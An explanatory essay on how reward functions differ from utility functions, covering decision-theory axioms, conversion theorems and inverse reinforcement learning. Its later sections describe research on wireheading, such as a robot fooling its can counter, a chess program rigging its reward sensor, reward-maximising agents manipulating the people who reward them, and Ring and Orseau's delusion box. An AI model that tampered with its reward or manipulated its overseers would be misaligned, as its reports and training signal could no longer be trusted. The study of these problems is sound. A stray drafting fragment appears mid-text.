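# Reward functions and utility functions: the difference, and why it matters for inferring preferences

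## What is a reward function, and what is a utility function?

A reward function and a utility function both use numbers to measure how well things go for an agent, which is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a robot or a program. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each step the reward function produces a number, and the program learns to make the total as large as it can. Utility functions are used in decision theory, the study of rational choice in economics and philosophy. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much a particular agent prefers them.

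Reward functions and utility functions are easy to confuse because reinforcement learning and decision theory both describe an ideal agent as one that maximises the expected value of some quantity. For many purposes the confusion is harmless, but it matters when an observer infers what an agent wants from its behaviour. The rewards used to train a program need not rank outcomes the way the trained program does, if it ranks them at all. Similarly, the pleasure a person gets from something need not match how much they want it.

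### Reward in a Markov decision process

Most of reinforcement learning rests on the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in a changing situation. It has five parts:

- States: the situations that can arise.
- Actions: what the agent can do in each state.
- Transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a): the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′.
- A reward function, R(s, a): the number that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Some authors let it depend on the next state as well.
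- A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1: how much a reward shrinks in importance for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything about the past that still affects the future. The reward function is a rule, while the reward signal is the stream of numbers that the agent, or the algorithm that trains it, actually receives. A broken sensor can make the signal differ from what the rule specifies.

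A standard textbook example is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, the robot gets a reward of −3, and someone has to rescue it before it starts again with the battery high. Suppose a successful step of searching brings in 2 cans on average and a step of waiting brings in 1. Suppose also that searching with the battery high runs it down to low half the time, and searching with the battery low drains it completely half the time.

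A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". Once the robot follows a policy, a sequence of states, actions and rewards unfolds, and the return adds up the rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Chance affects the sequence, so the robot's task is to maximise the expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

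With these numbers and a high starting battery, searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low has an expected return of about 13.8. Waiting forever yields 10, and searching regardless of the battery yields 8.75. Recharging earns no reward, but it is still the best action on a low battery. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter in a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes reward, which measures how desirable a state or action is right now, from the value of a state, which is the expected return from that state under a given policy.

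The best behaviour depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. If γ is lowered to 0.5, the robot with a low battery gets a higher expected return by waiting (2) than by recharging (about 1.7). An observer who wants to explain the robot's behaviour by its rewards therefore needs to know, or guess, how it discounts future rewards.

### Utility and gambles

Decision theory instead starts with a set of preferences, then uses numbers to represent them. There is no reward signal, and there need not be a sequence of steps.

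The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking. Numbers that carry only an order are called ordinal utilities, and they are not enough to compare gambles by their averages. Suppose one gamble has even odds between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has even odds between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But replacing 5 with 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

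The remedy is to ask about the gambles directly. Frank Ramsey suggested this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in the 1940s. We offer our traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

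The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to be 4, and those numbers describe the same preferences. In general, if u represents someone's preferences over gambles, then so does a·u + b, for any constant b and any positive a. Utility is therefore said to be unique up to a positive affine transformation. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way, since they differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree.

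The expected utility of a lottery L, with outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on that occur with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

EU(L) = Σ pₖ u(Oₖ)

Why should anyone's preferences follow this formula? Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that they do if they satisfy a few conditions. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets out a version with five axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
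- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if one lottery is worse than a second, which is worse than a third, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.
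- Reduction of compound lotteries: only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many stages of chance produce them.

Not everyone accepts all of these as demands of reason. The best-known defence is the money pump argument for transitivity. A person whose preferences run in a circle will pay a little for each swap to an option she prefers, and end up with what she started with, minus the money. Completeness is harder to defend, and Robert Aumann doubted in 1962 that rationality requires definite preferences between options that nobody will ever face. Continuity implies that you would accept some small enough chance of death in exchange for a good chance of £10. Many people deny this, but Stefánsson points out that they would presumably cross a road to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

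The theorem takes preferences as given and shows that we can represent the agent *as* maximising expected utility. Stefánsson stresses that nothing in it implies that the utility number corresponds to anything the agent recognises. CeSIA's chapter describes a utility function as capturing an agent's "subjective preferences or satisfaction", but the theorem doesn't establish anything about satisfaction. Two people can have identical preferences over every possible gamble even if one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other considers it merely the least bad option. Their utility functions would match, and without further assumptions we couldn't compare how much each of them gains from the trip.

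There is also a dispute about what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences simply represent what a person chooses or would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains a person's choice, though the person can also choose against it. The dispute matters for inferring preferences from behaviour because, if preferences are just choices, nobody can choose against their own preferences by mistake.

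### The two compared

The table gives the most common usage. Some authors depart from it.

| | Reward function | Utility function |
|---|---|---|
| What is it defined over? | A state, an action or a single transition | Outcomes or whole histories and, through expected utility, gambles over them |
| Whose is it? | It belongs to the task, as a designer or the surroundings set it | It belongs to the agent whose preferences it represents |
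| Does the agent receive it? | In the standard model, yes: a number arrives after each action | No, nothing arrives |
| Who can observe it? | Anyone who can read the rule or record the signal | Nobody directly; an observer infers it from choices |
| What changes it? | A change in the task, such as a designer's new scoring rule | A change in what the agent prefers |

Another difference is that adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, whereas adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. Suppose each step in a maze before the exit earns −1, with no discounting, so the best policy is to take the shortest way out. If we add 1 to each of those rewards, every route scores 0. If we add 2 instead, the best policy is never to leave. Adding a constant to the total return of every route would not change which is best, but a constant added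 to each reward counts once per step, so longer routes gain more.

### Why reward comes from outside the agent

The second row of the table follows the convention in reinforcement learning, which counts the source of reward as part of the environment even though it is often physically inside the agent. A robot may compute its rewards on a chip inside its own casing, and whatever serves as reward in an animal presumably arises inside its body.

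By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will is outside the agent. Reward must be outside the agent's control because it defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, but the agent may still know exactly how its rewards depend on its actions. Even then, it may find the task hard, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it.

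The boundary between agent and environment is a modelling convention. One can describe a driver as choosing pedal and steering movements, muscle twitches, the torque on the tyres, or where to go, and each description puts a different amount of the world inside the agent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers problems where a pre-processing step could count as part of either the agent or the environment. The optimal value function then depends on where one draws the line, and the same theoretical analysis can give different performance guarantees for two equivalent descriptions of one problem.

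Authors don't agree on where utility belongs either. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats the utility function as part of the agent's definition, which must be in place from the first time step. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, place it outside both agent and environment, as part of the problem the agent's designer has to solve, which is close to the role a reward function plays elsewhere. *Model-based Utility Functions* also blurs the distinction from the other side, by counting the observed reward as one possible utility function, the one that reinforcement-learning agents have. The paper proposes it for cases where nobody knows anything about the environment in advance, so there is no model to use in defining a better one.

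So a reader can't tell from the term alone which concept an author means. It's safer to check what the function takes as input, who or what sets it, and whether the agent receives any signal.

### What people mean by "utility is not reward"

The slogan is common in writing on AI safety and covers at least three claims, which are easy to confuse because all of them are plausible.

One claim is that the two functions differ in mathematical type, because a reward attaches to a moment and a utility can attach to a whole course of events. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a paper on systems of many learning agents, makes this distinction. Each agent's reward function reflects the state of the system at one moment, and is therefore potentially observable, while its utility function reflects its ultimate goal and can depend on its full history. For example, someone who wants to see Bangkok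 exactly once has a preference about the whole journey. A function that gives a reward of 1 for every visit to Bangkok would reward the second visit too, unless the state includes a record of the first.

Reward functions and utility functions have different types but are related. A reward function and a discount factor together define the return, which assigns a number to every possible history and so has the form of a utility function. Converting a utility function into a reward function is harder, and Stuart Armstrong's theorems address when it is possible. *Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Edinburgh lecture by Abel and Herrmann (2025), lists the axioms under which reward can express a goal. Four of them also appear in Stefánsson's list: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth, "temporal γ-indifference", is a condition about time and has no counterpart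 in a theory of one-off gambles.

Other writers are distinguishing between two agent designs. One tries to make the incoming reward as large as possible, and the other treats that reward as evidence about something else. Daniel Dewey's work on agents that learn what to value centers on this contrast. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a formal version, in which the agent does not know the true utility function at first and keeps a probability distribution over candidates. The example is a chess program that does not yet know which board positions are good. A referee scores positions, and the program uses the number it receives to revise its beliefs about their utility.

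The number an agent receives may not be the number the referee gave. This makes no difference to an agent that maximises the reward it receives, but for an agent that is trying to learn the utility of positions, a corrupted number is bad evidence. The two agents could receive identical signals from identical boards, so we can distinguish them only by how they use the signals.

Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward*, adapted from a 2019 talk, makes a different claim, that the goal a trained system pursues, if it has one, can differ from the reward used to train it. Mikulik warns in a footnote that the essay uses "utility" loosely, for the goal a system pursues, and doesn't define it precisely. The argument doesn't involve von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms or an agent designed to treat reward as evidence.

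In a comment on the essay, one reader wrote that they had understood "utility ≠ reward" as a contrast between utility-maximising and reward-maximising agents, and asked for different terms. Mikulik replied that he had chosen two familiar words to build intuition, and that his technical terms were the "base objective", which the training process selects for, and the "mesa-objective", which the resulting system pursues. He also suggested that he and the reader were drawing much the same distinction, between what is inside the system and what is outside it, but with a different emphasis.

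The commenter disagreed, and separated three levels:

- The selection pressure. For humans this is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well one's genes spread. For an artificial system it is the training reward.
- An inner signal that stands in for it. In humans this is the mechanism in the brain that dispenses pleasure.
- The goals that the agent finally pursues. The commenter's example is a reflective equilibrium, meaning the values a person would settle on after thinking them through, which might have nothing to do with either pleasure or fitness.

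I find... no

 (that fragment is a drafting slip, to be deleted)

Rats show why the inner signal needs its own level, separate from selection pressure. They will stimulate their own pleasure circuits if they get the chance, but they do not alter themselves to believe that they have left many descendants. A machine built from scratch to make paperclips, by contrast, has a final goal but no inner signal to tamper with.

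This taxonomy comes from a comment thread, and some of its cases are hypothetical. The commenter does not know how training could produce an agent with goals but no inner signal, and claims only that such an agent is logically possible. Still, the taxonomy explains a good deal of confusion, because "reward" can mean either the selection pressure or the pleasure signal. Mikulik distinguishes the selection pressure from everything inside the agent, while the contrast between agent designs is mostly between the signal and the final goal. A person who turns down an intensely pleasurable drug acts on a goal and against a signal, so an observer who measured only the pleasure would predict the wrong choice.

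### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes an environment and a reward function and looks for a good policy. In Abel and Herrmann's definition, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes an environment (here the states, actions and transition probabilities, without any rewards) and some behaviour, and looks for a reward function that explains the behaviour. The explanation also needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the agent's preferences and beliefs produce its actions. The simplest assumption is that the agent maximises its expected return. The inferred reward need not be a signal the agent ever received. Suppose a researcher finds that a penalty for each minute of travel and another for each change of train account for commuters' routes. The commuters never received these penalties as a signal. The inferred function has the step-by-step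 form of a reward function, but like a utility function it is an observer's description of what somebody prefers. *Utility ≠ Reward* suggests also using IRL on trained AI systems, as one way to find out what they are pursuing. Those systems have a real training reward as well, which may differ from the inferred one.

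## When can a utility function be rewritten as a reward function?

A reward function assigns a number to each step of a process, but people often care about how the process ends or about its whole course. It isn't obvious whether these preferences can be expressed as rewards for individual steps. That depends mostly on how much of the past the reward may take into account and on whether the process ever ends.

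### Armstrong's conversion

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Utility versus Reward function* starts with a very broad definition of reward, as a function that assigns a number to each history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far. The reward in a Markov decision process, by contrast, depends only on the present step. Armstrong defines utility over worlds, which include both the agent's history and whatever the agent never observes. Utility can therefore depend on how a state came about. In a commenter's example, a world of happier people would be better than ours, but killing everyone alive to make room for them would be terrible.

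Armstrong proves four theorems, one for each direction of conversion when the number of steps is fixed and one for each when the steps never end. When the number of steps is fixed, rewards are easy to convert into a utility function, since the utility of a world is the sum of the rewards along its history.

To go from utility to rewards, pick any policy as a baseline. For each history h, let V(h) be the expected utility if the agent follows the baseline from then on. The reward for a step is the change in V:

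R(hₜ) = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁)

The rewards add up to the last V minus the first, because the values in between cancel. The first V is a constant that the agent's choices don't affect. At the end there are no choices left, so the last V is the expected utility of the finished history. An agent that maximises expected total reward therefore also maximises expected utility.

Suppose an agent presses button a or button b three times, and its utility is 1 if it presses only a and 0 otherwise. If the baseline is "always press b", V is still 0 after one or two presses of a, because the baseline would press b next. V rises to 1 after the third press of a, so the rewards for the three presses are 0, 0 and 1.

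For a process that never ends, Armstrong adds discounting, so bounded rewards always add up to a bounded utility. To turn a utility into a reward, he divides each change in V by that step's discount, which cancels the discounting. This works if the utility "asymptotically ignores the future", meaning that after a long enough history, the agent's later choices make almost no difference to expected utility.

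His counterexample uses the same two buttons, but the agent presses them for ever. The utility is 1 if the agent only ever presses a, and the baseline is still "always press b". V is 0 after any number of presses of a, so every change in V is 0, and so is every reward. An agent that presses a for ever therefore gets a utility of 1 but a return of 0, the same return as an agent that presses b. In the three-press version, the whole reward came with the last press, which the endless version doesn't have.

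This shows that the construction can fail, but it works in this example with a different baseline. If the baseline is "always press a", V is 1 until the first b and 0 afterwards. The only nonzero reward is then a penalty for the first b, whose discounted value is 1. The penalty has to grow without limit the later the first b comes. With γ = 0.9, it is about 37,600 at step 100. No bounded reward can represent this utility function, because bounded discounted rewards give nearly the same return to any two histories that agree for the first thousand steps. A single b at step 1,001 would barely change the return, but it would reduce the utility from 1 to 0.

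For some goals, even unbounded rewards aren't enough. Suppose the goal is to press *a* infinitely often, and the running total of discounted rewards approaches 1 whenever the agent achieves the goal and 0 whenever it doesn't. The agent could press *a* until the total passed 2/3, then *b* until it fell below 1/3, and repeat this forever. It would press *a* infinitely often, so the total should approach 1, but it would keep falling below 1/3.

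Utilities that do ignore the distant future can also require unbounded rewards. Armstrong's example counts presses of a and gives later ones less weight. If a press at step t adds 0.95ᵗ to the utility and the discount factor is 0.9, the matching reward is (0.95/0.9)ᵗ, which grows without limit and is about 223 by step 100.

The proofs also assume that the agent calculates every expectation exactly, so Armstrong limits the equivalence to logically omniscient agents. He suggests that in practice a utility function is more useful to a designer who knows which outcomes are ideal, and a reward function to one who knows which local moves are good. In chess, for example, it's easy to define a win, but most of the problem is working out how much each move changes the chance of winning.

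### The coin collector

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward can't depend on the whole past, which rules out some ordinary preferences. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat a discounted sum of rewards as only one possible form of utility. They give another in a footnote, where an agent collects gold coins in a maze with traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out, and zero if it doesn't.

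Suppose the agent reaches the last room with an empty bag. It can take 100 coins for certain, or an even chance of 250 or 10, and then it leaves safely. The gamble yields 130 coins on average, so an agent that maximises expected coins gambles. An agent with logarithmic utility takes the 100 coins, because their utility is ln 100 ≈ 4.61, while the gamble's expected utility is ½ ln 250 + ½ ln 10 ≈ 3.91.

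Now suppose the agent arrives with 1,000 coins in the bag. The certain option brings the total to 1,100, with a utility of about 7.00. The gamble brings it to 1,250 or 1,010, with an average utility of about 7.02. The agent therefore gambles this time, even though the room and the offer are the same.

If the state records only which room the agent is in, no Markov reward function produces both choices, because it has to assign the same rewards to the offer whatever is in the bag. Adding the coin total to the state solves this. The reward can then be the logarithm of the total when the agent leaves, and zero before that. Alternatively, the agent could be rewarded at each find with the increase in the logarithm, but a trap would then have to subtract all the reward earned so far. Going from 100 coins to 200 would earn 0.69, and going from 1,000 to 1,100 only 0.10.

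Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, suggest the same remedy for other goals that depend on the past. Adding the coin total to the state of a maze with 500 rooms and up to 1,000 coins increases the number of states from 500 to about 500,000. An observer also has to know what to add. One who leaves out the coin total will find the agent inconsistent, which is one of several ways to misread its attitude to risk.

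### The axioms behind summed reward

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which preferences can be expressed this way. If preferences over histories, and over lotteries between histories, satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, the reward for each step can be the change in utility, much as in Armstrong's construction. But the agent, or whoever supplies the reward, may then need a complete memory of the past. To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

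Let t be a step and let A and B be two possible futures, with t·A meaning "t, then A". For each t there has to be a number γ between 0 and 1 such that, whatever A and B are, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A with probability γ/(1 + γ)

The simplest case is γ = 1, where the odds are even. Suppose a coin toss will send our traveller to Cardiff or to Amsterdam, and one trip must begin with a day stuck at an airport. The axiom requires her to be indifferent to which trip has the delay, even if she much prefers Cardiff.

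In terms of utility, the axiom amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting a step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it has to shrink every such difference by the same factor. If B is the empty future, with a utility of 0, and r(t) is the utility of the step alone, this becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

Applying the equation again to A, and so on down the history, gives a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that any preferences of this form satisfy all five axioms.

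A traveller who wants to visit as many different cities as possible breaks the fifth axiom. Let t be a visit to Bangkok. After t, visiting Bangkok again is no better than staying at home, which requires γ(t) = 0, but visiting Cardiff is still better than staying at home by the same amount as before, which requires γ(t) = 1. The coin collector also breaks the axiom, because finding 1,000 coins reverses its preference between the two offers, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

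Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already derived a similar equation from a condition they call memorylessness, meaning that an agent's ranking of the futures that start from a state doesn't depend on how it reached that state. Their multiplier can be any positive number. Fixing it at 1, which gives a plain sum, requires a stronger condition, additivity, under which the past also doesn't affect *how much* better one future is than another. (They treat ordinary discounting as a chance that the process stops at each step.) In chess, unlike gymnastics, only the final result matters, so utility reduces further, to the difference between the values of the end state and the start state. They warn that in inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function may describe an agent's preferences badly unless those preferences satisfy additivity.

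Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a constant discount factor can fail too, even for preferences that don't look irrational. In the paper's example, someone walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, staying on the high path 50, and staying on the middle path 0. Jumping down to the low path straight away is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high one. Waiting one step first lowers these values to 70 and 60.

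Suppose we fit rewards with a constant discount factor of 0.9. On the middle path, 70 has to equal the reward for one more step plus 0.9 × 80, so that reward is −2. Staying there for ever is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 instead of 0. By the same calculation, each step on the high path earns −3, and staying there for ever is worth −30 instead of 50. Staying on the middle path is now worth more than staying on the high one, and Pitis proves that this reversal happens with every constant discount factor. Letting the discount vary avoids it. For example, a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path give 50 for staying and 60 for waiting one step.

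Pitis gets this more flexible form from three extra axioms. Under these axioms, the agent doesn't care which policy it follows if the policies differ only in ways that never affect what happens, it doesn't change its ranking of plans after taking the first step, and what it does far enough in the future stops mattering.

| | Added to the four axioms | Utility of a step and then A | The multiplier |
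|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | The three axioms above | reward + multiplier × u(A), on average | Can exceed 1, if there is discounting in the long run |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) u(A) | Any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Additivity | r(t) + u(A) | 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t) u(A) | Between 0 and 1 |

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

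Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider a designer who wants a reward function that conveys a task to a learning agent. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of events. They prove that each of these three types includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

One example of a goal that a reward function can't express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do as long as the agent sticks to it. The state contains only the agent's position, so the reward can't depend on which way the agent last moved.

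Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose the states simply alternate whatever the agent does. The return is then x + y, where x depends only on the action in one state and y only on the action in the other:

- Acceptable policies: x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁
- Unacceptable policies: x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂

Both pairs of policies have the same sum, so the two acceptable policies can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards are. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of their fifth axiom, because the better action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other.

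Tasks with no matching reward function aren't rare, at least in small examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

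A richer state can often repair a violation of the fifth axiom, but it doesn't help with goals that violate the other four. Suppose an autonomous taxi should be as fast as possible, provided that its average safety score isn't negative. A reckless trip scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, and a careful one scores 0 and 1. An even mix of the two averages 0.5 for speed and 0 for safety, so it is allowed and is preferred to a certain reckless trip, which isn't allowed. Now suppose each option is replaced by a careful trip with probability one half. The mix then averages 0.25 for speed, while the reckless option averages 0.5 for speed and 0 for safety, so it is allowed and becomes the preferred option. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function represents the goal, and therefore no reward function does either. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show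 that goals with constraints of this kind fall outside the reward hypothesis.

One response is to use several rewards at once. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional reward that picks out that set. In the two-state example, one reward could count uses of the first action and another could count uses of the second, with a required minimum for each. But Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power requires violating at least one axiom.

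Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, read the axioms as a list of what a designer gives up by writing down a reward. Completeness excludes goals with incomparable parts, such as happiness and justice. They also say that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals. That seems too broad, because the coin collector is averse to risk and still satisfies independence. Independence excludes only attitudes to risk that no utility function can represent, such as the taxi's.

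### Same policy, different function

It is easy to find a reward function that leads to a given policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of +1 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot wants as many cans as possible, and uses this reward to make the robot search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. In the original office, this policy is also the best way to collect cans. If people then start bringing the robot three cans at every step it waits, waiting becomes better according to the owner's utility function, but the robot still earns the most reward by searching and recharging as before.

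Pitis proves that for any constant discount factor below 1 there is exactly one reward function that gets both the best policy and its utility right, but it can still rank the other policies wrongly. In the cliff example, the fitted rewards correctly favour going straight down to the low path but reverse the order of the other two paths. This error matters if an agent never finds the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

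Where Armstrong's conversion works, it preserves the ranking of every policy, but the rewards can have the agent's beliefs built into them. Suppose someone sends a parcel abroad and will never learn whether it arrived. Her utility is 1 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and she believes that the post delivers 90% of parcels and a courier 80%. Her history includes her choice but not whether the parcel arrived, so the reward for using the post is 0.1 higher than for using the courier. If she hears that the post has become unreliable, the courier now has the higher expected utility under the same utility function, but the old rewards are still higher for the post.

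A designer can't always avoid this by finding one reward function that works in every environment. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward function, but no single reward function works in all of them.

Rewriting a utility function as a reward function also doesn't establish whose preferences it represents. Bowling and colleagues apply the same theorem to an agent's own goals and to the goals a designer has for it. If a taxi company and its passengers ranked all possible trips in the same way, they would have the same r and γ, and we couldn't tell from those values whether the taxi itself preferred anything.

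## How would an agent that maximises reward behave differently from one that maximises utility?

Converting between utility and reward assumes that the agent receives exactly the rewards that the reward function specifies. An agent in the physical world may be able to change the reward it receives, for example by covering a sensor or rewriting the program that computes its reward. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on what it maximises. The agents in this section are idealised, and their designer fixes their objective in advance. Whether training produces agents of either kind is a separate question.

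### The two decision rules

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives both rules for the simplest case, in which an agent takes one action and receives one reward. Let P(s | a) be the probability that action a leads to state s, and P(r | s) the probability of receiving reward r in that state, both according to the agent's own beliefs. Each agent picks the action with the highest value of V(a):

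- Reward maximiser: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r, summed over states and rewards
- Utility maximiser: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s), summed over states

Both agents make the same predictions about which state will follow an action. The reward maximiser then scores the reward signal it expects to receive in that state, while the utility maximiser scores the state itself. If the signal equals the state's utility, u(s), in every state the agents can reach, each action has the same value for both agents.

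Suppose the can-collecting robot gets its reward from a counter in its bin, and let u(s) be the number of cans actually in the bin. A search that brings in 2 cans is worth 2 under either formula. The robot then discovers that holding a magnet to the counter makes it read 10. Using the magnet is worth 10 to a reward maximiser and nothing to a utility maximiser, so learning how the counter works makes the reward maximiser worse at collecting cans. The utility maximiser may still read the counter, but only to find out how many cans there are.

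This kind of interference is usually called wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* compares the two agents to the two sides in the debate over Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you the most pleasant delusions possible but make you useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, while a utility maximiser would not, assuming its utility function favours something outside its head. Sensors are part of the world too, however, and the paper acknowledges in its appendix that some utility functions directly favour self-delusion.

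### Dewey's value learners

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected rewards, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. People may reward the agent when they get what they want, but the agent treats their satisfaction only as a means of getting rewarded. A sufficiently capable agent will predict how the people who reward it will act, and may manipulate them if that yields more reward than doing the work. Dewey therefore expects that highly intelligent reward maximisers will often pursue goals that conflict with people's.

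The alternative is an observation-utility maximiser. It has a utility function U that assigns a number to each whole interaction history h, meaning everything the agent observes and does, and it maximises

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) U(h)

A utility-maximising agent applies its utility function, U, to the histories it predicts while planning, so it doesn't need to receive a reward afterwards. Tampering with a reward sensor gains it nothing unless U assigns value to the sensor's readings.

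The class of utility maximisers is very wide, and Dewey acknowledges that we can write any agent in this form. For example, an agent that always turns left maximises a U that is 1 for histories in which it only turns left and 0 for all others. Reward maximisers also belong to the class, since the return assigns a number to each history. We therefore can't predict how an agent will behave from the fact that it maximises utility unless we also know what U is.

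Somebody also has to write U down, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. A value learner starts with many candidate utility functions instead, and the designer specifies what counts as evidence for each. It maximises

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h)

The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for a history, weighting each candidate by how probable it would be given everything in that history.

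Taking the weights from the end of the history gives the robot a reason to ask what its owner wants. Suppose it thinks the owner is equally likely to want cans or bottles, with a utility of 1 for each item of the right kind. It can collect ten of one kind straight away, or ask first and have time for only nine. Collecting without asking has an expected utility of 5. Asking has an expected utility of 9, because by the end the robot will know which kind counts. If it scored the same history with its present weights, nine items would be worth only 4.5, so it would not ask.

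A value learner can also have an incentive to tamper with its evidence. In an example from *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 on both. If the program loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, the evidence fits only the second utility function, so the program values this plan at 1 and prefers it to a neutral position.

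The paper proves more generally that a value learner that takes every reward at face value assigns each action the same value as a reward maximiser does. After a reward of r, the only candidate utility functions left are those that give the state a utility of r, so their average is also r. Treating reward as evidence therefore changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent also allows for the evidence being false.

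The proposed remedy allows the agent to take an action only if the rewards it predicts have the same probabilities as the rewards its beliefs about utility would lead it to expect. The program may not rig the sensor, because that would make a reward of 1 certain, while the program assigns only a 1/3 probability to losing being worth 1. Losing without rigging the sensor has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, just as you can learn whether there is milk in the fridge by looking, even though deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate.

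In a toy simulation with 20 states, a reward maximiser always chose a state where its sensor gave a false maximum reading. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with accurate sensors. The theory covers only a single action and a single reward, and how to choose the initial probabilities robustly is an open question. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) reports a full solution to the manipulation problem for agents that hold probabilities over utility functions, but cautions that nobody yet knows of general agents with these features.

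### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau generalise this temptation in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. The environment's output passes through the box before it reaches the agent, and each of the agent's actions includes a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

They consider four agents based on AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs up every computable environment and that no real computer could run exactly.

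| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations | Feeds itself the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
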